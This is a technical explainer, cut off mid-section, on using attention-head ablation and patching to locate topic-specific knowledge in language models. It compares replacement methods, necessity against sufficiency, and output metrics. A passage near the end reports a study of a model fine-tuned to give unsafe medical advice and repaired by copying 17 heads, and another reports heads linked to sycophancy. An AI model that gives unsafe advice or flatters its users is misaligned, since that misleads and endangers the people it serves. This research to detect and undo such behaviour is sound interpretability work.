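# Identifying the attention heads that carry topic-specific knowledge from changes in a model's output

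## Attention heads and the replacement test

An attention head is a small unit inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. GPT-2 small, an early model that researchers still study because it takes little compute to run, has 144 heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers. Larger models have thousands. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to find out how trained networks compute their answers, have proposed functions for many of these heads. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2024) sorts the proposed functions into four stages: recalling knowledge, picking out what matters in the prompt, reasoning, and preparing the wording of the answer.

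A common way to learn what an attention head does is to replace its output with something uninformative, run the model again and see how the answers change. If the model then fails questions about medicine but still answers questions about music, it would take much more evidence to show that the head holds the model's medical knowledge. Understanding why requires knowing what a head adds to the computation.

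### From prompt to logits

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. From then on every token position carries a running sum of vectors, the residual stream. Each layer adds to the sum twice. Its attention heads add their outputs, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that works on each position separately, adds another vector. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write this as an equation, which reads as follows with the attention term split up by head:

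$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + \sum_{h} z_i^{\ell,h} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at token position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $z_i^{\ell,h}$ is the output of head $h$, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the MLP. (The equation leaves out normalisation, a rescaling step that makes some of what follows approximate.)

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials.

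A single logit means little, since adding 1 to every logit changes no probability. Researchers therefore often use the logit difference, or margin, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", that could be the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". Because the model's final vector is a sum, the heads' direct contributions to the margin can be added together. Effects on probability can't be added this way. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a component which adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

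### What one head adds

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, rewrote the attention computation so that two separate operations become visible. Dropping the layer index, the output of head $h$ at position $i$ is

$$z_i^{h} = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^{h}\,\bigl(W_O^{h} W_V^{h}\bigr)\,x_j$$

The weights $A_{ij}^{h}$ determine where the head attends. They are positive and sum to 1 over the positions $j$ up to and including $i$. The head computes them by comparing a "query" from position $i$ with a "key" from each position $j$. The matrix product $W_O^{h} W_V^{h}$ determines what the head copies by converting the vector at the attended position into the vector that the head writes. Elhage and colleagues call the two halves the QK circuit and the OV circuit.

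The induction head is the standard example. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a head that attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and raises the logit of whatever token it attends to. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the logit of "sat". An induction head has no topic, because this rule works for any pair of tokens.

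Since head outputs add up, replacing a head means subtracting one vector from the stream and adding another. This is easy to get wrong in code. Most implementations concatenate the heads' intermediate results and multiply them by one large output matrix. The multiplication mixes the heads, so a slice that belonged to one head beforehand contains contributions from all of them afterwards. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that zeroed a slice after the mixing and compared it with the correct version on GPT-2 small. The two sets of head effects were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

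### Four things "encoding a topic" could mean

Suppose the replacement is right and the medical answers do get worse. At least four different facts about the head could lie behind that.

*The head's weights store facts.* Attention layers can do this without MLPs. Wong (2025), in *Paying Attention to Facts*, studied toy models that have none, and worked out by hand a single head whose OV weights return the birthplace and home of three people, six facts in all. Something similar seems to occur in real models. Geva and colleagues took cases where an attention layer had produced the right answer, and checked whether any head's OV weights, read as a table from token to token, linked the subject to that answer. They found such a head in 30.2% of cases in GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and 39.3% in GPT-J (6 billion). In GPT-2 the links were spread over 150 heads, and the heads with the most links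 held hundreds each. Reading the weights this way is approximate, because heads act on processed vectors and not on raw tokens.

*Attention heads retrieve facts that earlier layers have assembled.* For a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", Geva and colleagues describe how early MLPs add many related attributes at the subject's last token, and attention in later layers then extracts the one that completes the prompt. Cancelling the early MLP outputs at that token reduced the share of subject-related words among the top 50 tokens decoded there by about 88%, while cancelling attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. In 68.2% of queries, the model's final answer was the top token in the attention output of at least one layer. That answer ranked about 1,000th, on average, in the subject's own vector, so the heads select it rather than pass along a finished answer.

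Researchers have not settled how cleanly storing and fetching divide between MLPs and heads. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) supports a strict division, in which heads pass information about the sequence to MLPs that hold the memories. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) reports that standard transformers memorise more than every altered design in its comparison, and presents this as evidence that heads and MLPs memorise together. This result and the weight tables of Geva and colleagues make it unsafe to assume that a head only fetches.

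The head may detect the topic, writing something like "this is medical text" into the residual stream for later components to use. A head that detects the topic doesn't necessarily affect the answer, so *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tests the two separately: it ranks heads by sensitivity to content, zeros the top-ranked ones, and compares the effect on answers with that of zeroing random heads. A head can also affect the answer without detecting the topic. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026), removing one set of heads lowered task accuracy without degrading the model's measured representation of the concept.

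*The head serves a question format that is common in the topic.* Medical test sets tend to be multiple-choice, and some heads specialise in that format. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) describes "Correct Letter" heads in DeepMind's Chinchilla model, which seem to rely partly on a general feature for "Nth item in a list" and partly on the identity of the label. According to *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), these heads attend from the final token to the correct label and promote that letter, and there is tentative early evidence of other heads that collect the content of the chosen option. None of these functions is specific to medicine. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) uses a synthetic task to separate the knowledge needed to answer a question from the ability to handle the format.

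The four meanings lead to different expectations once a researcher replaces the head. The entries below are deductions from the mechanisms, not measurements.

| If the head... | Questions on the topic | The same facts in another format | Questions on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| stores facts | Some answers fail, the rest hold | The same answers fail | Only other facts in the same weights suffer |
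| fetches facts | Answers fail for the relations it handles, such as location | They fail again, if the model takes the same route | The same relations suffer |
| detects the topic | Milder harm across most questions | The harm persists | Little or no harm |
| serves a format | Harm to questions in that format | No harm | Equal harm in that format |

All four rows predict harm in the first column, so a careless experiment that measures only that column can't tell them apart. Storing and fetching are the hardest pair to distinguish from outputs. Removing a head that fetches a fact leaves the fact in place at the subject's position, but finding it there requires looking inside the model.

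### The test as a procedure

Heimersheim and Nanda set out the basic procedure for a pair of prompts. Adapted to topics, it runs like this:

1. Collect topic prompts that the model answers correctly, and control prompts on other topics. Match the two sets for format, length and difficulty.
2. Run the unmodified model on both sets and record the margin for each prompt.
3. Replace one head's output, run everything again and record the new margins. The replacement may be zero, an average, or the head's output on another prompt.
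4. Take the average fall in margin on each set. This is the damage, $D_h(\text{topic})$ and $D_h(\text{control})$.
5. Compute the specificity, $S_h = D_h(\text{topic}) - D_h(\text{control})$.
6. Repeat for every head, select the heads that score highest, and measure those again on prompts that played no part in the selection.

The last step helps rule out heads that were selected by chance, because among a thousand heads a few will score well on any small set of prompts. Comparing the selected heads with others is a further check. For each experiment, *Head Pursuit* (2025) draws ten random sets with the same number of heads in the same layers as the selected set, but none of the same heads.

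The choice of prompts determines what the test can find. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, swapping activations between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will reveal components that deal with the particular politician. It will miss components that register that the person is a political leader, or that lead the model to name a country, because the model uses those equally on both prompts.

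### Three claims inside one assumption

Inferring a head's topic from a change in output assumes that the change is large enough to detect, has a consistent direction, and is confined to the topic. One can check each assumption separately, and a head may satisfy one but not another. Huang's experiment illustrates this, although it concerns a skill rather than a topic. The target task was completing a repeated sequence of four words, the control task was adding two numbers, and the measure was the log-probability of the right answer. Huang picked the five highest-scoring heads on 100 examples and tested them on another 100.

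Removing one of the five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 nats on average, which cuts its probability by roughly a third. Removing random heads lowered it by an average of 0.029 nats, or 0.051 when they came from the same layers, and none of 1,000 random draws matched the effect of the selected five. Accuracy would have been a poor measure because the model scored 99.5% on the copying task, where it can lose confidence without changing any answers, and 0.0% on addition, where accuracy cannot fall further.

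A topic-specific head should push towards right answers across the topic, so removing it should lower the margin on most topic prompts. An average over prompts can hide whether this happens. Huang's ranking of all 144 heads was very stable between the two halves of the data (rank correlation 0.974), but the ranking uses averages, so its stability does not show that removing a head moves the margin in the same direction on most prompts. Removing heads does not always harm performance either, since the model improved slightly when Huang removed some of the random sets of heads.

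The result fell short on *confinement*. Replacing the five heads hurt copying more than addition by 0.139 nats, but random heads produced a gap at least that large often enough to give p = 0.078. In a larger rerun that Huang had committed to beforehand, the gap shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). Specificity was, however, statistically significant on DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2 small (p = 0.001). Addition was also an awkward control, since GPT-2 small cannot add, and damage to an ability that a model lacks is hard to interpret. Huang therefore had five heads with a large, repeatable effect but no good grounds for saying what the effect was specific to. Anyone who claims to have found a "medical head" would also need to show specificity, which requires at least testing control topics on which the model does well.

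### Necessity and sufficiency

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines two terms common in this literature. A component is *necessary* for a behaviour if removing the component makes the behaviour disappear. It is *sufficient* if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. The replacement test removes a component, so it mainly tests necessity.

To test whether a head's output is sufficient, the researcher runs the model on a corrupted prompt, where it lacks the information it needs, inserts the head's output from a clean prompt, and checks whether this restores the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising and the reverse, inserting a corrupted output into a clean run, noising. Denoising is a looser test than the definition suggests, because the inserted output already reflects what earlier layers did with the clean prompt.

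Their invented example shows how the two tests can give different results. A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer reads both words and raises the logit of "Prize". Corrupting the head's output makes the model lose the answer, so the head is necessary. In a run on random words, restoring only the neuron brings "Prize" back, but restoring only the head does not, because "Peace" is still missing.

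Conversely, a head can be sufficient without being necessary. Suppose a model answers correctly when a score is above zero, and the score is −2.5 plus the contributions of two heads. Each head adds 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, so the clean score is 3.5 and the corrupted score is −0.5. Inserting one clean head into the corrupted run raises the score to 1.5, which gives a correct answer, so either head is sufficient in the denoising sense. Zeroing one head in the clean run leaves 0.5, which is still correct, so neither head is necessary. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves the general point for an idealised model in which contributions simply add. In that model, patching measures the difference between a head's contributions on two prompts, ablation measures its whole contribution on one, and neither quantity limits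 the other.

Necessity also depends on the experiment. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) argues that both terms should be applied only to the interventions and contexts tested. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that an ablation supports the claim that a particular change to the model altered its behaviour on the tested prompts, but does not by itself show that the behaviour has a unique location.

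Removing an important head may change the model's output little because another head performs the same function. Heads also depend on one another, so removing one may disable several and make that one look responsible for a function they share.

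## What the head is replaced with

The measured damage depends on both the head and what replaces its output. The same head can look essential when researchers replace its output with zeros, but nearly useless when they use an average instead. Both results can be correct because the two replacements remove different things.

To see what each one takes away, it helps to split the head's output into parts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads that emerge when a model trains for reasoning, writes the output as an average over a reference dataset plus whatever remains on a particular prompt. For a topic such as medicine, one can split the average again:

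$$z^h(x) = g + t + d(x)$$

Here $g$ is the head's average output on general text, $t$ is how far that average shifts on medical text, and $d(x)$ is the part of the output specific to prompt $x$. A head that only detects the topic has a large $t$ and a small $d(x)$, while a head that fetches individual facts has a large $d(x)$.

| Replacement | Removes | Keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
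| Zero | $g$, $t$ and $d(x)$ | Nothing | Can the model answer with no contribution from this head? |
| Average over general text | $t$ and $d(x)$ | $g$ | Does it matter that the head responds to the topic or the prompt? |
| Average over medical prompts | $d(x)$ | $g$ and $t$ | Does the head help tell one medical prompt from another? |
| Output on a random medical prompt | $d(x)$, and adds another prompt's $d$ | $g$ and $t$ | Does the answer survive wrong details from this head? |
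| Output on a matched counterfactual prompt | Whatever differs between the two prompts | Whatever they share | Does the head carry the detail that changed? |
| Another head's output | $g$, $t$ and $d(x)$, and adds foreign content | Nothing | Does the model need this head's output, or will any head's do? |
| The same head's weights from another model | What the head's own weights learned differently | The residual stream the head reads | Did training change what this head does with its input? |

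### One prompt, three replacements

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the unmodified model has a margin of 5.0 on the prompt "A stroke damages the", where the margin is the logit of "brain" minus the logit of "engine". The head contributes 2.0 of this through $t$, because medical text mentions organs more often than machines, and 0.5 through $d(x)$, which concerns strokes in particular. The constant $g$ adds nothing to the margin directly, but removing it disrupts later layers, which lowers the margin by 1.5.

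- Zero removes all three parts. The margin falls to 1.0, so the damage is 4.0.
- The average over general text keeps $g$. The margin falls to 2.5, so the damage is 2.5.
- The average over medical prompts keeps $g$ and $t$. The margin falls only to 4.5, so the damage is 0.5.

A researcher who used only the medical average would discard this head, although most of what it contributes is a medical signal. The medical average preserves that signal because it is the same on every medical prompt, whereas an average over general text contains little of it. Finding topic-specific heads therefore requires a reference set that covers many topics. The set should also share the format of the test questions, because an average over encyclopedia paragraphs would remove the signal that the prompt is a multiple-choice question along with the signal that it is about medicine.

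### Why zero disturbs later layers

Zeroing is the oldest and simplest of these methods. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces it to Michel and colleagues (2019), who zeroed the 144 heads of BERT, an early language model, one at a time and found that most contributed little.

Setting a head's output to zero can make the model fail even when the head carried no information about the prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect a component's resting state to be zero. Suppose a head adds nearly the same vector to the residual stream on every prompt. Training fitted the weights of the later heads and MLPs to a stream that contained this vector. Without it, the normalisation step rescales a different sum, later heads compute their queries and keys from the result, and their attention may land on the wrong tokens.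 Researchers call these inputs to the later layers off-distribution because they are unlike the inputs those layers received in training.

*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives the same reason why zeroing an irrelevant component can harm relevant ones above it. The paper cut a model down to the components that one task needs, and had to keep more of the model to maintain good performance when it replaced the discarded components with zeros instead of averages.

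Zeroing many heads at once presumably makes this worse. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) first zeroed random groups of 32 heads, then ran a second round with groups of 8 to reduce confounding from the broad damage. Comparing with random heads from the same layers, as Huang did, also helps, because zeroing those heads also removes a constant from the input to later layers. It doesn't fully solve the problem, because some heads have a much larger constant than others.

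Whether a head's output is replaced with zeros or averages sometimes hardly matters. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five heads from Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 40.6 points with zeros and 36.3 with averages, and the score on plain arithmetic fell by 60.2 and 55.4 points. The differences between the two methods are no larger than the spread between random subsamples of the data. But the paper uses zero ablation throughout its main work, so the agreement shows that heads that matter when replaced with zeros also matter when replaced with averages, not that a search with averages would have picked the same five.

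*Thinking Sparks!* replaced heads with averages in preliminary tests. Replacing a set of "reasoning" heads lowered the score from about 60 to about 50, and so did replacing a set of heads from the base model. The paper therefore used zero ablation for its main analysis. That is a risky reason to prefer zero ablation, because off-distribution damage could itself produce a difference between two sets of heads. However, the paper treats a large drop under zero ablation only as evidence that the model needs the heads when nothing replaces them, not as a faithful estimate of what the heads normally do.

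### Separating missing information from false information

Replacing a head's output with its average can also cause problems. If a head writes one vector for "brain" and another for "liver", the average is a mixture that the head may never produce.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can cause damage. *Deletion* removes information the model was using. *Spoofing* inserts information that makes the model treat the prompt as a different one, or that is so inconsistent with the rest of the residual stream that later activations become incoherent. Only the damage from deletion measures how much the model relied on the head.

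Their remedy, optimal ablation, replaces the head's output with whichever constant does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathcal{L}\bigl(M(x;\, z^h = a),\; M(x)\bigr)$$

where $M(x)$ is the original model's prediction, $M(x; z^h = a)$ is its prediction with the constant inserted, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart they are. No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average. The proof is short: a random replacement's expected damage is an average of the damages from many constants, and an average can't be lower than the best of them. Zero, the mean and the output on an independently drawn prompt all ignore the current prompt, so any damage they cause beyond the optimal constant's must come from spoofing.

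Li and Janson measured the excess in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component among heads and MLPs, the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 17.7% as much as a random prompt's output and 33.0% as much as the mean. Most of the damage from the usual replacements on this task was therefore disruption.

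However, optimal ablation can miss heads that carry topic knowledge, just as the medical average can. Its constant carries no information about which prompt the model is reading, but it can carry information that all the prompts share. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts with the average over the task's own prompts and adjusts it for up to 1,000 steps to lower the model's loss. If every prompt is medical, the adjusted constant will tend to keep the medical signal, because that signal helps lower the loss. To avoid this, a researcher would have to fit the constant on a mixture of topics and then measure the damage on each topic separately.

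### Borrowing an output from another prompt or head

An output taken from another prompt is a vector that the head really produces, but it may conflict with the rest of the residual stream. If the original prompt is about a stroke and the replacement comes from "Hepatitis damages the", the head adds information about the liver while the rest of the stream still carries information about a stroke. The damage to the model's output then reflects both the loss of the right detail and the presence of a wrong one, so researchers average over many replacement prompts to keep any single wrong detail from dominating.

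A matched counterfactual limits the conflict by changing as little as possible. As with the prompts about Merkel and Biden, the test detects only what differs within the pair. Pairing "A stroke damages the" with "Hepatitis damages the" keeps the medical topic and tests for the particular disease. Pairing it with "Overheating damages the" also removes the medical topic, so the test would also detect a head that responds to that topic.

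Li and Janson think well-made counterfactuals were the best available measure of deletion before their own method. On IOI, the optimal constant and counterfactuals ranked components similarly (rank correlation 0.907), while zero gave a much less similar ranking (0.590). But Li and Janson object that a counterfactual's borrowed output still depends on the original prompt, so it can leak useful information, and that somebody has to invent a suitable partner for each prompt, which may be impossible for broad behaviours. Medicine is broad in this way, since it is hard to say what the non-medical counterpart of a question about drug interactions would be.

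Replacing a head's output with another head's output is rarer. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used this method to check a comparison between induction heads and "function vector" heads in 12 models. The outputs of function vector heads carry a compact description of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. In the main experiment, they replaced outputs with averages, and removing function vector heads hurt the model's ability to learn from examples more than removing induction heads did. They report that their findings held when they instead used zeros or the output of a randomly chosen different head. The effect of using another head's output is hard to interpret on its own, because the replacement removes one head's output and duplicates another's. The method is more useful for checking a comparison between two groups of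 heads, since both groups are treated the same way.

### Noising and denoising

Noising replaces a head's output in a clean run with its output from a corrupted run, and denoising does the reverse. The two methods can rank heads differently because of how the heads' effects combine.

Both procedures also work on sets of heads. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, note that a researcher can test a proposed circuit by restoring it in a corrupted run or by corrupting everything outside it in a clean run. After a restoration, the clean signal can still reach the output through components outside the circuit. Corrupting every connection outside the circuit is a stricter test because it blocks those routes.

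The result also depends on how the researcher corrupts the prompt, as tests of factual recall show. An established method adds random noise to the vectors for the subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", then restores one part of the model at a time to see which parts bring back the answer "Paris". Li and Janson compared this noise with replacing the subject's vectors by a fitted constant in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. The noise left some information about the subject in place, cutting the average probability of the right answer from 30.6% to 12.3%, while the constant cut it to 8.7%.

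The two corruptions gave different results when Li and Janson restored the attention outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time, at the last token. With the constant, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability. With noise, no group of five recovered more than 20.2%. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, recovery was higher with noise, averaging 7.0% compared with 1.7% with the constant. The effect was thus concentrated in a few layers with the constant, but weak and spread over many layers with noise. Because these results are for whole layers of attention, they narrow the search for heads without identifying any.

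### Whether later attention may change

Replacing a head's output changes the residual stream, from which later heads compute their attention patterns. Olsson and colleagues defined two versions of zero ablation. In *full ablation*, everything downstream can change in response. *Pattern-preserving ablation* takes two runs. The first leaves the model intact and records every attention pattern. The second zeros the head but forces all heads to use the recorded patterns, so only the content that later heads carry can change.

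The difference could matter a great deal for a topic detector. Suppose a head marks the text as medical, and later heads respond by attending to the name of the disease. Full ablation would capture that effect, but pattern-preserving ablation would miss it because the later heads would still attend to the disease name. If full ablation of a head does much more damage than pattern-preserving ablation, the likely explanation is that removing the head changes where later heads attend.

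In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) removed single heads from small models to measure the effect on predictions of human reading times, and found similar results with both kinds of replacement. Reading times have little to do with retrieving facts on a topic, so this is weak evidence that the choice doesn't matter when looking for a head that carries medical knowledge.

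### When the replacement decides the finding

Miller and colleagues took a published circuit for IOI in GPT-2 small and tested it in different ways. The original authors had replaced everything outside the circuit with averages and recovered 87% of the full model's margin. Using outputs from other prompts instead of averages lowered the score, while computing the averages from more prompts raised it. Replacing individual connections between components instead of whole outputs pushed the median well above 100%, so the circuit appeared to do the task better than the full model. The original authors might have settled on a different circuit if they had used one of these other tests.

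A score above 100% could mean that the circuit is wrong. To rule this out, Miller and colleagues used a tiny transformer that the tool Tracr had compiled from a known program, so they knew the correct circuit. The program reports what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One attention head uses its input only for the position of each token. Zeroing the connection to that input destroys the position information, so the circuit must include the connection. Substituting the value from another prompt leaves the positions unchanged, since they are the same in every prompt, so the connection appears unnecessary. Earlier work had tested three automatic search methods against the circuit found by zeroing and judged them imperfect, but all three scored perfectly against the circuit found by substitution.

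Both circuits are correct, but for different tasks. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of replacement is part of the task's definition. For IOI, the circuit found by replacing outputs with zero includes the components that make the model output a name at all. Replacing outputs with an average preserves the information that a name comes next, so the circuit doesn't need those components. Likewise, a claim about a medical head is incomplete unless it states whether the replacement preserved the information that the question is medical.

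Li and Janson similarly found that the choice of replacement affected how the hand-built IOI circuit compared with circuits found by a search algorithm. When they replaced the removed components' outputs with the mean, the output on a random prompt or the output on a counterfactual prompt, the algorithm found smaller circuits that did 84% to 85% less damage than the hand-built one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size did only 29% less damage.

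### Copying heads between models

The donor can also be a second model. An exploratory experiment from 2026 used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and a version of it further trained to give bad medical advice. The experimenter ran both on the same question and, at selected places, replaced the retrained model's activations with the original's. This is denoising with a corrupted model instead of a corrupted prompt.

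A search over 784 heads and 224 MLP slices selected 17 heads, all in layers 12 to 19. Another language model then rated replies to 36 new medical questions without being told which system had written each one.

| System | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Bad model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Bad model with 17 heads copied | 27 | 8 | 1 |

The repair was nearly complete, and accuracy on a school science test stayed at 100%. After the experimenter loosened one setting, a similar search on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original. On multiple-choice questions, copying the 17 heads affected science as well as medicine. It moved the medical margin by 8.0 logits and the science margin by 4.3, while copying 17 random units moved them by 1.5 and 0.2.

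The experiment copied the 17 heads' outputs, not their weights, so it does not show that these heads hold the model's good medical judgement. As in any denoising test, the outputs depend on earlier layers, so the heads may merely have passed on a safe answer that was already forming. The bad model's extra training reportedly adjusted the MLPs. If it changed nothing else, the 17 heads had identical weights in both models, and copying the weights would have had no effect.

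The experimenter also described the result as one-way, meaning that the bad model can be cured but the good model can't be corrupted by the same means. The evidence that the good model can't be corrupted comes from a different intervention. The experimenter computed the average difference between the two models' internal states and added this single direction to the good model. Safe answers fell from 14 to 9 out of 15, but a random direction of the same size also lowered them to 12, and the real direction produced only one more unsafe answer than the random one. The proper reverse test would be to copy the bad model's 17 heads into the good one, and the experimenter says success there would overturn the conclusion.

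The asymmetry therefore compares 17 heads with one direction. Even if the proper reverse test failed, several explanations would remain. The good model might have other heads that also deliver safe advice, so corrupting 17 would not be enough. The bad outputs might have an effect only in combination with the altered MLPs. The experimenter prefers a third explanation, that the extra training overrode the safe behaviour without erasing it, so a small change can restore it, but there is no compact unsafe component to copy into the good model. That is plausible, but the experiment used one random seed and one kind of training, and did not test the idea on a model whose weights had all changed. The copying shows only that, on these questions, the original outputs of those 17 heads were enough to make the bad model mostly safe.

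### Copying weights

Copying weights avoids one of these difficulties. Let $X$ be the residual stream in the receiving model and $X'$ the stream in the donor. Copying an output inserts $F_{\theta'}(X')$, the donor's computation on the donor's input. Copying weights inserts $F_{\theta'}(X)$, the same computation on the receiver's input, so any difference in the answer must come from what the new weights do, not from information the donor had gathered earlier.

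For each token, *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) swaps chosen weights in a pretrained model for those of a fine-tuned version, then computes the token's activations. Later tokens can attend to these activations even if the model processes those tokens with different weights. The study trained four models of roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters on statements about which actors starred together in which films, then prompted them to name a co-star.

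Grafting all the weights at just two places, the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt, nearly recovered the accuracy of the fully fine-tuned model. Grafting everywhere except those two places recovered almost none of it. In some cases either place was enough by itself. This suggests that the model has two routes to the fact, attaching it to the name early on or looking it up at the end. When twenty real Wikipedia articles about films replaced the templates, both routes were weaker, but the pattern was the same.

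A further experiment examined the second route, using a donor that had learned the film facts and a receiver that had learned only the style of the sentences. At the last token, grafting the MLPs and the attention output matrices worked nearly as well as grafting the MLPs and all the attention weights. Leaving out the output matrices reduced top-5 accuracy (how often the right name is among the model's five best guesses) by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama 3. Attention therefore helps recall new facts, in addition to selecting which tokens to draw information from.

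All the heads in a layer share one output matrix, so none of this identifies a single head. One could graft only the slices of the weight matrices that belong to one head, but the donor and receiver would still have to be closely related models, or the new weights would not read the receiver's residual stream correctly. Grafting also detects only differences between the two models, so finding the heads that carry medical knowledge would require a nearly identical model that had never learned any medicine.

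## Whether the output moves in a consistent direction

After a researcher replaces a head, each prompt has two lists of logits, one from the intact model and one from the altered model. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the change in logits is a vector of 50,257 numbers for each prompt and head. Researchers usually compress that vector into a single score, and some scores lose the direction of the change.

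### What each measure keeps

| Measure | What it records | Direction | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether the top answer is right | Only when an answer flips | Changes too small to flip an answer |
| Loss | Minus the log-probability of the right answer | Towards or away from the right answer | Changes once the model is nearly certain |
| KL divergence | How far the whole distribution moved | None | Whether the change helped or harmed |
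| Margin | Right answer's logit minus a wrong answer's | Towards or away from the right answer | Changes that move both answers equally |
| Vector of logit changes | The change in every logit | All of it | Nothing, but it is hard to summarise |

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) shows how much accuracy-like measures can miss. Its model, Laya, chooses among options that each have a name and a description. When the researchers moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, the model often followed the name. They then replaced each of the model's 448 heads with its average output. No head changed the share of questions on which the model followed the name by more than 8.8 percentage points. In logits, the name's lead over the correct description averaged 7.5, and 21 heads changed that lead by more than 1, but taking 1 off a lead of 7.5 rarely flips an answer. A threshold can also exaggerate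 a head's importance. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that if many heads contribute and one happens to push the answer over the threshold, that head seems to be all that matters.

Loss is continuous but flattens out as the margin grows. With two possible answers, raising the margin from 7 to 10 lowers the loss by less than 0.001 nats. Raw probability has a similar problem near zero. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, restored clean heads one at a time in corrupted runs of the IOI task, where the model has to name the person who receives something. One head in the last layer of GPT-2 small is known to push the output away from the right name. The right name's probability in the corrupted run was already 0.03, so restoring the head could lower it by 0.03 at most. Their rule for detecting a head required a fall of about 0.027. Restoring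 this head lowered the probability by 0.022, so it went undetected, although its effect was visible in the margin.

KL divergence compares whole distributions. If $p_i$ is the intact model's probability for token $i$ and $q_i$ the altered model's, then

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence between the original and changed output distributions is zero when they match and positive otherwise, so it measures how much the output moved but not in which direction. If a model gives a right answer and a wrong answer 50% probability each, raising either one's logit by 1 produces a divergence of 0.12 nats.

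A search based on KL divergence can therefore find heads that matter more for one kind of prompt without showing what they do. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) looked for heads that serve one of three kinds of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user. For each head, they divided the KL divergence from zeroing it on one kind of prompt by the average for the other two. Of 96 heads in Gemma-2-9B-it, an open model from Google, 26 were selective for agreement that keeps the peace, and none were selective for the other two kinds. The ratio doesn't show whether those heads promote or restrain the agreement, or how large their effect is, since 0.02 divided by 0.01 is the same as 2 divided by 1. When Jain and colleagues removed all the highest-priority heads for that kind of agreement together, the disruption was less than 5% of the layer's causal effect.

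The margin shows the direction of a change and doesn't saturate, but the result depends on which wrong answer is chosen. For "A stroke damages the", a head that raises the logits of all organs equally changes the margin between "brain" and "engine" but not the margin between "brain" and "liver". Zhang and Nanda consider this kind of cancellation an advantage in the IOI task, where comparing two names screens out heads that promote names in general. In a search for medical heads, the same screening could be useful, but it could also remove the heads the researcher wants if the goal is to find those that detect the topic.

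A margin can also change because the model has become worse in general. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that in a corrupted run, where the model favours the wrong answer, indiscriminate damage lowers that answer's score and so improves the margin. In a clean run, the same damage lowers the right answer's score, which looks like lost knowledge. They recommend checking each answer's score separately and computing several measures, since this takes little extra computation.

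### Two definitions of consistency

Let $v_h(x)$ be the logits of the intact model on prompt $x$ minus the logits after replacing head $h$. The damage on that prompt is the part of this vector that affects the margin:

$$\delta_h(x) = v_h(x)_{\text{right}} - v_h(x)_{\text{wrong}}$$

*Sign agreement* is the share of prompts on which replacing the head lowers the margin:

$$A_h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\delta_h(x_i) > 0\right]$$

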